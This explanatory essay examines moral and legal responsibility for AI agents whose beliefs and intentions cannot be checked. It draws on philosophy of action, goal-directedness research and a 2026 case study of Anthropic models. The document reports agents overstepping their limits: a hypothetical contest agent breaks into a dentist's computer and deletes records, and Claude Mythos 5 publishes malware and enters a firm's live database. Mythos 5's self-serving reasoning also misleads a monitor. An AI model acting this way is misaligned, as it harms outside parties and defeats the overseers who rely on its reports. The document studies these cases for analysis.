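# Moral and legal responsibility of AI agents whose inner states cannot be verified

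## What does it mean to hold someone responsible, and why are AI agents a hard case?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. When an agent does harm, someone has to decide whether the agent, the people and companies behind it, or no one should answer for it. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long-standing ways of deciding such questions about human beings, most of which depend on a person's inner states, meaning what the person believed, wanted, intended, understood or felt. Nobody can yet establish with any confidence what an AI agent's inner states are, or even that it has any.

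Suppose a small software firm rents an AI agent from its developer, enters it in an online programming contest and instructs it only to win. Overnight the agent runs short of computing power, finds a dentist's badly protected computer on the internet, guesses the password and moves part of its work there. To make room, it deletes a folder that turns out to hold six years of patient records. It wins the contest. Nobody at the firm or the developer asked for the break-in, and they learn of it only when the dentist calls.

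### Several questions about one harm

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things here. The agent is causally responsible because its commands wiped the folder. We can say this without knowing anything about its mind, just as we can say that a flood or a failing disk was responsible for lost records. Blame requires more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may deserve no blame for it. A young child can also cause harm without meeting the general requirements of moral responsibility.

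Liability to pay is different again, because a person can owe money for a loss without having done anything wrong. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, mentions the insurer who must pay for storm damage to a house even though nobody did anything wrong. Liability to punishment is more serious. A fine and an award of damages might cost the software firm the same sum, but whoever imposes the fine intends it to hurt, while any hurt from paying damages is a side effect of compensating the dentist. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart’s Punishment and Responsibility*, thinks this difference in intention helps explain why the rule against punishing the innocent has more force than the corresponding limits on compensation.

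The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made the best-known attempt to sort these meanings. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) lists his four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity. Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as those of an employee whose job was to watch the agent overnight. Capacity-responsibility, which matters most for AI agents, is what people mean when they say that someone "is responsible for his actions". In the passage that Gardner reproduces, Hart names the capacities as understanding, reasoning and control of conduct, which let a person understand what law or morality requires, deliberate and reach a decision about those requirements, and keep to it. Hart treated these capacities as psychological facts about a person, not as a legal status, so a person can have them in part.

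Gardner objects to some of this but accepts the central idea. On his account, responsibility in its basic sense is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering justifications or excuses, including bad ones. No rule can confer that ability. If a parliament passed a statute declaring the contest agent responsible for its acts, and the agent lacked the ability, its responsibility would be a legal fiction. Judges would have to treat the agent as responsible, but it would still be unable to explain itself in this way.

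This test is awkward to apply to AI agents, which nearly always give a fluent answer when asked why they did something. Gardner holds that being guided by reasons and citing them afterwards are a single ability. This is plausible for humans, but less obviously true of a system that learned from human writing how explanations usually go.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers also disagree about whether there is only one kind of moral responsibility. Gary Watson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished two kinds, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from that person's own values and so reveals something about them morally. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct and respond adversely when they do not get it. Because that response can be harsh, accountability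 raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. For example, a man's cruelty may fully reflect his own values, but it may still be unfair to respond with full force if his upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for the standard he broke.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory also needs answerability, which means that one can ask an agent for its reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, people are responsible for something if they can in principle be asked to justify it, which makes sense only if it reflects their judgments about reasons. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can be looking for a cause, but it makes no sense to demand a justification. Smith holds that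 what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others.

Shoemaker and Smith ultimately disagree about cases like that of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks the attachment reflects on who she is even though she has no reasons to give for it. Smith thinks it does rest on reasons, which lie in the history mother and son share, but she admits that she sees no way to settle the question rationally.

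The disagreement between Shoemaker and Smith matters for AI agents. Suppose the break-in came from a stable tendency in the system to put winning ahead of other people's property. If Shoemaker is right, the act might be attributable to the agent even though asking for its reasons would be pointless and sanctioning it would be unfair, so the agent would be responsible in only one sense. If Smith is right, a system that cannot answer for the tendency is not morally responsible for it in any sense, and describing the tendency is more like describing a defective product. On either view, it is useful to distinguish attributability, answerability and accountability, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

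### Excuses, exemptions and the two stages of blame

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) roughly divides the pleas that turn aside resentment into two groups, which Watson later named excuses and exemptions. Someone who offers an excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", accepts that the man is a fully responsible agent and denies only that this injury showed ill will. An exemption such as "He's only a child" means that the child is not a fitting target of resentment, at least for the time being. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is exempt, seeing a person to manage, treat or train. They may talk and even negotiate with such a person, but, Strawson wrote, "you cannot reason with him".

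The software firm could offer an excuse, "It took the dentist's computer for part of the contest's own equipment", or claim an exemption, "It's only a program", but it cannot comfortably do both. An excuse presupposes an agent from whom we could demand proper regard for the dentist. If the firm pleads that its AI agent made an honest mistake in the full moral sense, it concedes that the program is such an agent, which is probably more than it wants to concede. If the exemption is sound, there is nothing to excuse, and "mistake" just means "malfunction".

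Blame therefore has two stages, which correspond to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsible agency and retrospective responsibility. The first is to decide whether the agent has capacity, meaning the general abilities it needs to be held responsible for anything. Only if it does is the second stage to decide its culpability, meaning how much blame it deserves for this particular act. An exemption defeats blame at the first stage, and an excuse defeats it at the second.

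The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood, believing it is the right one. The first was hurrying to a golf game and skipped the chart. The second checked the chart, which was wrong because of a rare laboratory error. Both have the capacities of normal adults and both acted in ignorance, but only the first is to blame for being ignorant, so the second stage can depend on why the agent was ignorant. Judging the contest agent in the same way would require knowing what it took the dentist's computer to be and whether it skipped a check it could have made.

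A person can also have the capacity for responsibility in some areas of conduct and lack it in others. Gardner describes a man who has checked his door twenty times and goes back again, convinced that he left it unlocked. He can give no intelligible reason for the checking, but he remains answerable for what he does when not acting under the compulsion. An AI agent's capacity could conceivably be partial in the same way.

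### What criminal and civil law require

A crime normally consists of a wrongful act together with a guilty mind, or mens rea. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, wrote that all advanced legal systems characteristically make liability to punishment, at least for serious crimes, depend on certain mental conditions. Someone who was unconscious at the time, or mistaken about the physical consequences of his movements, is not liable. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without Consciousness*, gives the example of Hamlet, who kills Polonius by stabbing through a curtain at what he thinks is a rat or a dangerous intruder. His ignorance affects how one should judge the killing. The law grades guilty minds, usually from purpose down to negligence. In many countries a person who enters someone else's computer commits a crime only if he knows that he has no permission. Against a human intruder,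 a log like the agent's would therefore help prove the act, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that knowledge.

Lacking a guilty mind is different from having an excuse, although Hart treated them as the same. A woman who breaks into a computer because a blackmailer has threatened her family knows what she is doing. On Gardner's analysis, she has committed a criminal wrong but has a defence, whereas a woman who sincerely thinks the computer is her own has not committed that wrong. Gardner requires a guilty mind because law works by guiding people, and they can be guided by a rule only if they are aware of the facts that would put them in breach of it. The requirement therefore makes sense for anyone able to take a legal rule into account when deciding what to do. Whether an AI agent does that, or merely behaves as if it did, is again a question about inner states.

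Civil liability, by contrast, aims to repair the claimant's loss, and the claimant has less to prove and a lower standard of proof to meet. The usual ground is negligence. A court compares what the defendant did with the care a reasonable person would have taken, often without having to decide what the defendant was thinking. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm even if no fault is proved. The dentist may therefore recover money from the firm or the developer even if nobody can establish the agent's inner states. Some civil wrongs, such as fraud, do require a particular state of mind, and in those cases the problem of verifying inner states remains.

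### How an AI agent works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a loop that computer scientists commonly use to picture agency. The agent receives information about the current state of its surroundings and a number for how valuable that state is to it. It selects one of the available actions, which puts it in a new state, and the loop begins again. Over time, the agent learns which choices bring the most value in the long run.

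Many current AI agents run a version of this loop around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to carry out tasks. Someone types in a goal, and the model writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, followed by a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes more reasoning and another command. This can go on for hundreds of steps. In the contest case, one step would return a list of computers the agent could reach, another would try a password and fail, and a later one would get in. No person chose any of these steps, and the goal, the single word "win", did not rule any of them out.

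Most theorists set two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that even fairly simple artificial agents arguably meet both. They adjust their actions to circumstances in pursuit of a goal, which many philosophers regard as the central element of control, and they act on information about which actions are likely to work. Yet a program that saves the Earth's cities in Space Invaders earns no moral praise. The features it lacks might include long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness and some control over its own aims. The contest agent is far better at planning than the game-playing program, but it is much harder to tell whether it is ahead in the other respects.

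### What shows and what does not

The contest's scoreboard shows the agent's skill, but not the states that matter for blame. Guessing a password takes some reasoning, but success at it is no sign that the system understands why one should leave a dentist's files alone, which is part of what capacity requires. The log records which commands the agent issued, but we can't tell from it whether the agent registered that the computer belonged to someone, which matters for culpability. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, describes present systems as powerfully intelligent and goal-directed but not clearly competent enough to participate fully in practices of praise and blame. He connects this with the responsibility gap, the worry that blame may seem due for a harm when no one meets the conditions for it.

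Nobody can see directly into human minds either, so judges and juries infer what a defendant knew from what the defendant did and said. But they also rely on an assumption that seldom comes up, which is that human beings are responsible by default, subject to exceptions. Gardner notes that this is why it is natural to ask "Why did you do that?" when a human being knocks you over. No such default exists for AI agents. Their human-sounding prose doesn't justify one, since they would probably write that way whether or not they had the states that such prose expresses in people. Anyone who wanted to hold an AI agent responsible would first have to argue that it has the capacity for responsibility, which most criminal trials take for granted.

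How serious this is depends on why the states are unknown. Some are unknown only because nobody has checked. Whether the agent registered that the computer belonged to an outsider, for example, is a question about a functional state, which is defined by its role in producing behaviour, whether or not anything is felt. Investigators could rerun the agent many times, with and without the dentist's name on the login page, and see whether its behaviour changed. The results would be evidence of what the agent responds to, though not quite proof of what happened that night.

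Other states may always be impossible to verify. People who hold different theories of consciousness could agree about everything the system does and every detail of how it works, and still disagree about whether it feels anything. The same may be true of whether it understands a wrong, if that takes more than responding correctly to it. More measurements would not help in these cases unless theorists first settled which theory is true.

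It is unclear which inner states cannot be checked and which simply have not been checked yet. Fleig-Goldstein argues that identifying beliefs and desires inside AI systems will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, but not that it always will be. He also proposes that the right behavioural test could reveal a commitment to norms, much as a memory test shows that a person can remember without anyone locating the memory in the brain. If he is right, some states that now seem impossible to check could be checked, and a legislature could reasonably require companies to keep logs and submit their agents to testing before it decides how to treat those agents. If a state really cannot be checked, waiting gains nothing, and courts and legislatures will have to choose a rule despite the doubt.

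## Does skill at planning make an AI system an agent?

The contest program is clearly an agent in the computer scientist's sense, since it observes and acts in a loop. Moral philosophers need a narrower sense, because only an agent can be capable of responsibility. A flood, for example, can destroy a dentist's records, but it does not act. Whether the contest program's skill at planning makes it an agent in the narrower sense depends on what agency is, and philosophers have given several answers.

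### Action caused by beliefs and desires

On the standard theory, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and an action is intentional when the agent's mental states explain it. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants light in the room and believes that flipping it will produce light. Her desire and belief give her a reason to flip the switch, and they also cause her to do it. If she instead trips in the dark and her elbow hits the switch, she still has the desire and the belief, but she has not turned on the light intentionally, because they did not cause her to hit it.

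Davidson also thought that having an intention is the same as having a suitable desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now reject this view, though it is still fairly common in other parts of philosophy. Someone can want another drink and know how to get one without intending to have it, because an intention settles what the person will do, and the desire and belief may not.

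List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a version of the theory that is easier to apply to machines. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its environment based on both. The contest agent seems to have something that fills each role. Its record of the task includes the shortage of computing power, the instruction to win serves as a goal, and its commands depend on both. It may even have something like an intention, since it writes a plan early in the night and carries it out over many later steps. If functional states are enough for List's conditions, the agent probably meets them.

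Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small OpenAI language model move through mazes drawn in text characters, one square at a time. They trained simple programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, showing roughly where the agent and the goal were, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found, as one would expect if the model had representational states in List's sense.

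Some philosophers reject this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several who argue that any attempt to explain action in terms of simpler components will fail, and others, inspired by Kant, who hold that action must be studied from the agent's own perspective. If the Kantians are right, listing a program's internal states will not show whether it acts, and nobody knows whether the contest agent has a perspective of its own.

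### Predicting a system by its goals

Daniel Dennett avoided the search for inner states by taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do whatever would be rational given them. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. The stance helps a great deal with the contest agent, though not with a volcano, which geologists predict better from physics. Someone who knew only that the agent had been told to win and was short of computing power could guess that it would look for more computers. Nobody could work that out from the billions of numbers that make up the model.

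List accepts Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as the definition of agency. The contest agent is an intentional system by Dennett's definition. On List's view it probably is one, but researchers could still disprove this by showing that nothing inside the program works like a belief or a goal.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further and tried to describe moral agency without mentioning minds. On their account, an agent is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The contest agent reads the results of its commands and issues new ones without waiting for a person, so it is interactive and autonomous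 at almost any level. Its adaptability is less clear, because an engineer who looks at the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, sees nothing change overnight, while an observer who looks only at the commands sees the program alter its approach after a password fails.

These criteria are easy to apply because they concern things anyone can observe, but even very simple systems can meet them. A heating controller that learns when a household gets up arguably meets them all, yet nobody blames it when the house is cold.

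### Companies as agents

People have long treated companies as agents although no company has a brain, and List and Philip Pettit argue that companies really are agents. Economists cannot make sense of what a firm does without attributing goals and beliefs to the firm itself. List reasons that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. This reasoning applies to firms and states, but not to the pedestrians who happen to be in a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

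A company's judgments can also differ from those of its members. Suppose the software firm has three directors and enters a contest only if its AI agent is reliable and the prize is worth the fee. Anna accepts both claims, Ben accepts only that the agent is reliable, and Carla only that the prize is worth the fee. If the board votes on each claim separately, both pass by two votes to one and the firm enters, even though Ben and Carla each think it should stay out. List cites formal results showing that, in general, a group cannot always stay consistent if it settles each question by counting its members' views on that question.

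In the 2021 paper, List extends this account to AI. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with people in place of electronics. If individual people and groups can both be agents, there seems to be no reason in principle why a computer could not be one.

List also points out that people constitute a company, but they only cause an AI system to exist and run. A company does nothing unless some human being acts, whereas the contest agent can work all night in an empty office. In one respect this strengthens the case for AI agency, because the break-in was not just an employee's act described in another way. But a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no human members. When the firm's board discusses whether it would be wrong to use a stranger's computer, each person on it already understands what "wrong" means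 and can answer for his or her own part.

List responds to this worry by saying that it doesn't matter how a system manages to respond to reasons as long as it does, and that an AI system would need a different mechanism from a company's. This is true, but someone would still have to build the mechanism and show that it works, and List does not claim that anyone has. The comparison with companies is therefore good support for the idea that something without a brain can act intentionally, but much weaker support for the idea that an AI agent can reason about right and wrong, because a company gets that ability from the people it hires.

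### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition excludes a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves as though it wanted to stop the water, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

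Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by sliding left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. A mouse that chooses right might be after the cheese, or it might always go right.

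The experimenter now reverses the odds, lowering the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to find out. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left. Next, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for instance by putting it in a random square whatever it does. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, its choices should stop depending on where the cheese is. To check whether the mouse cares about being in a particular position for its own sake, the experimenter can hand out cheese regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice.

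Investigators could test the contest agent in the same way. They could alter the contest so that extra computing power no longer improved the score, let the agent discover this, and see whether it still looked for other people's computers. If it stopped, that would be good evidence that it had broken in to win.

By this test a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs that learn from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished program generally does not, because its policy is frozen once training ends.

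Agents built on language models also have frozen weights, but they can change course without retraining when someone tells them in plain words that the world has changed. They therefore come closer to passing the test on their own than the programs that Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

In one version of the maze experiments, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and Arghal and colleagues found that the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. The model's behaviour therefore mostly changed when the effect of having the key changed, but something other than the key's usefulness also drew the model to it. A stronger model might ignore the useless key, but the result suggests that passing the causal test is a matter of degree.

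The outcome of the test also depends on what the investigator records. If the investigator recorded only computing power, and not the contest result, the agent would appear to want computing power for its own sake.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see it, there is no ice, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Two forecasters predict each move, and each scores the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did, so a perfect forecast scores 0. One assumes the mouse moves at random, always gives a probability of 0.5, and scores −0.69. The other assumes the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes, gives a probability of 0.8 to moves towards it, and averages −0.50.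 The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. It would be 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

The number is best understood as a measure of evidence. It falls when almost any behaviour would achieve the goal, because success then shows little. It also depends on which outcomes one looks at. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any program that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. For the contest agent, one would have to look at the effects of its text, such as the final ranking or the deleted folder.

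A low score may also mean only that a system lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities. They asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. They tested each necessary skill separately and calculated how well each model would do if it used its skills fully. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, a model's skills should yield 16, and its towers average 15.5. The model scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement its skills allow.

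Most of the models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and encouraging them to try hard helped only somewhat. Developers have since replaced those models, but skill and goal-directedness are still distinct. Even a poor planner can be fully goal-directed if it uses all the ability it has toward its goal. The contest agent's victory is therefore primarily evidence of its skill and only indirectly evidence of its goals, since a brilliant planner can leave much of its ability unused.

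In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are not very damaging. For example, they point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. But MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero in that case, which seems right.

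Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Similarly, the contest agent's conduct fits "win", "win before the deadline" and "get the highest number on the scoreboard" about equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Even so, some goals fit a system's behaviour far better than others, and it is useful to know which. But the fine differences may be the ones that matter for blame. An agent that wanted to win and did not care whose computers it used might issue the same commands as one that mistook the dentist's computer for part of the contest's equipment. If the two agents were people, we would judge them very differently.

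### Acting without a model of the world

All this may seem to assume that an agent looks ahead. Some programs do not. In reinforcement learning, or RL, a program tries things out, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to them. Engineers call such a program model-free if it never learns to predict what its actions will bring about. When training is over, it simply looks up an action for the situation it is in. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even these programs can act intentionally. ("System 1" is the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking.)

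Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, which does not require planning. On this definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. The program's rewards can stand in for wanting. Training made the action more likely because the action tended to produce the result, and this can perhaps stand in for acting on a belief, although Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching the word. They also cite Davidson's remark that people do not deliberate every time they act intentionally. For example, an experienced driver who brakes for a cyclist does so intentionally, even if she doesn't think about it first.

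The obvious objection is that looking up an action is closer to a reflex. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a model-free program cannot predict what its action will cause or explain it afterwards, and that it is hard to see how it could obey an instruction such as "do not lie". They compare its behaviour with automatism, the legal term for conduct a person is unaware of, such as something done while asleep.

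Psychologists distinguish habits and reflexes from goal-directed behaviour. As Everitt and colleagues note, habits and reflexes are relatively insensitive to the value of their results, whereas goal-directed behaviour depends on it. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, the pressing has become a habit. A program with a frozen policy would keep pressing too, but the driver, if warned that a mechanic had swapped the pedals, would at least try to use the other one.

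Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free program may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the thermostat and its designers. If Ashton and Franklin are right, it is much harder to hold the program responsible, because nobody can blame a training environment.

Developers train language models partly by reward, so some of what the contest agent does, such as trying the most likely passwords first, may be habit in this sense. But it also writes down what it expects a command to do and revises its plan when the result differs. It is probably an agent under accounts based on behaviour or functional states, and a more convincing one than the thermostat.

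### Agents that nobody blames

Passing the causal test is not enough to make the AI system blameworthy for the loss of the dentist's records. A dog that has learned to open the fridge wants the sausages, knows where they are, and will try something else if its owner ties the door shut, so it would easily pass the test. So would a two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach a phone and then drops the phone in the sink. Both act intentionally, and the child's plan even has several steps. We may scold them, partly to train them, but we do not think either deserves punishment. List likewise holds that animals can be intentional agents but not moral agents, because they cannot judge their choices right or wrong, and the ability to do so is one of his conditions for responsibility.

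Agency is necessary for responsibility, since without an agent there is no act to blame anyone for, but the dog and the child show that it is not sufficient. Greater skill at getting what they want would not make either of them responsible. A cleverer dog would get more sausages, but it still would not be responsible for taking them. The child will become responsible for what happens to other people's phones, but she will first have to learn that a phone belongs to someone and why that matters.

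## How much can be found out about what an AI system knew and wanted?

Someone would have to investigate an AI agent to tell whether it has learned what that child still has to learn. Suppose the dentist hires an investigator to examine the contest agent. The investigator has the log, the agent's chain of thought, a copy of the model that she can run as often as she likes, and some tools for reading the model's internal activity. Detectives never have this much evidence about a human suspect, and they can't rerun the suspect's decisions. How much the investigator can find out depends on what she wants to know.

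### Knowing, understanding and feeling

She may want to know what the agent represented and pursued, for instance whether it registered that the computer belonged to an outsider. A functional state like this must affect either what the agent wrote or what it would have done in slightly different circumstances, so she can look for those effects. Her difficulties are practical, such as crude tools and tests that don't quite match the conditions on the night in question.

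It is harder to find out whether the agent understood that breaking in was wrong. She can test part of this in the same way, by inventing new cases and seeing whether the agent holds back when someone would get hurt. But one program might hold back because it treats the harm to the dentist as a reason not to break in, and another because training left it averse to anything that looks like hacking. The two could behave alike in every case she thinks of. To tell them apart, she would need to know what moral understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some require only a reliable response to moral reasons, while others also require concern for the people affected.

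Whether an AI system feels anything is even harder to establish than whether it has moral understanding. People who disagree about moral understanding at least expect it to show in how someone handles a difficult case, but feeling has no agreed outward sign, and without a settled theory of consciousness no measurement would reveal it. This may not matter for assigning blame, since some philosophers deny that blame depends on feeling.

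### Other minds and the mimicry problem

A version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of other minds, arises with human beings. A woman feels her own toothache, but when someone else has one she observes only the wincing and the swollen jaw. John Stuart Mill answered the problem with an argument from analogy. In my own case, he reasoned, a feeling comes between the injury and the wince. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do, so they probably have the feeling too. The usual objection is that Mill generalised from a single case. A stronger version of the argument treats other minds as the best explanation of other people's behaviour. They have the same kind of brain, with the same evolutionary history, and it would be strange if it produced pain in one person and only wincing in everyone else.

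A language model writes as we do, but it does not have our bodies or our history. It learned to write this way because developers trained it to continue human text, which is full of people explaining what they thought, wanted and regretted. A system that learned from such text will tend to produce the usual signs of a mind whether or not it has one, a difficulty called the mimicry problem.

An AI system's account of what it believed can be much weaker evidence than a person's. Suppose a colleague deletes your folder, and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that she knew it was yours. She says, "I had no idea it was yours." If 90 per cent of people who didn't know would say this, and 30 per cent of people who did know would, the probability that she didn't know rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. Now suppose the contest agent writes, "I thought this machine was part of the contest."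 If a system that had represented the machine that way and a system that was only writing what a person would write were equally likely to produce the sentence, reading it should not change anyone's estimate of which kind of system wrote it. Denials are no more informative, because developers also train models in how to talk about themselves.

A system that imitates the signs of a mental state could also have that state, so the mimicry problem does not show that the system has no mind. The problem also weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Imitation easily explains a sentence about regret, but it less easily explains how a program finds its way around a network that appears in none of the text it learned from. To do that, the program probably has to represent something about the network. Evidence other than the system's remarks about itself is therefore more reliable for an investigator.

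### Four intrusions and a withdrawn explanation

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had to investigate several of its own systems in this way. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. It published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. A longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and added a fourth incident that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

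All four incidents happened during exercises that measure how good a model is at hacking. The model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the real internet. The instructions also did not list the systems it was allowed to touch. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours and got into systems belonging to real organisations.

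The worst case, in Anthropic's judgment, involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the internet at about the thirtieth of its nearly 1,900 actions. It then decided to publish malicious software in a public repository from which programmers download code, expecting the fictional target to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security firms that deliberately collect suspicious code, but one leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. The repository removed the software within an hour.

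In July Anthropic said that Claude had believed the systems it found were part of the simulation, and arguably had good reason to. This explanation placed the fault mainly in the set-up of the tests. The evidence was largely Claude's chain of thought, in which it repeatedly called the internet simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew the inference, writing that it should not have been so definite about the model's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own statements. The new assessment attributed the conduct to biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and to recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. (Whether the conduct would count as reckless in law is a separate question.) Anthropic's researchers based this assessment on four kinds of evidence, which were not always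 consistent with each other.

### What Mythos 5 wrote

Soon after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 noticed that the repository's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those on the real internet. It next wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software in the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, citing as evidence the date, 2026, and security certificates that it did not recognise but that were genuine. When the security firms' systems installed its software, it described them as scripted actors.

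Anthropic's researchers read Mythos 5's chain of thought to see how the model described the results that came back from outside. It described them as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases, didn't address whether they were real in 27 per cent, and clearly called them signs of the real internet in three cases, or about 1 per cent. The researchers then showed the same results to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about its situation in the original run kept it from doing so, or from writing that it had.

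Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation. The fresh copies were asked directly, whereas the original run commented only when it happened to. The original run had also read an instruction saying that there was no internet. A woman whose employer tells her she is on a film set can reasonably assume that a police car is a prop, but she should start to doubt it if the officers arrest the cameraman. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

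One weakness of reading a model's chain of thought is that it can leave things out. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They replayed the situation with a range of models in a simulated setting. Among the runs in which a model went on with the attack, between 11 and 57 per cent contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people, depending on the model. When a chain of thought never mentions harm, the model may not have represented the harm, or may have represented it without writing it down, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

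The other weakness is that the reasoning can persuade its reader. Anthropic uses a monitor, also built on a Claude model, to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged about 1 per cent of the actions in the full Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50 per cent when Anthropic's researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results. The monitor had relied on the explanation that nothing was real, and Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same explanation in July.

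### What it answered when asked

Investigators can also stop a transcript at any point, insert a question and let the model reply. Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the software, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250 and close to zero around the time of publication. Late in the run it jumped to about 40 per cent, just after the transcript was condensed into a summary. A summary contains no new evidence, and the figure had fallen just after an earlier one.

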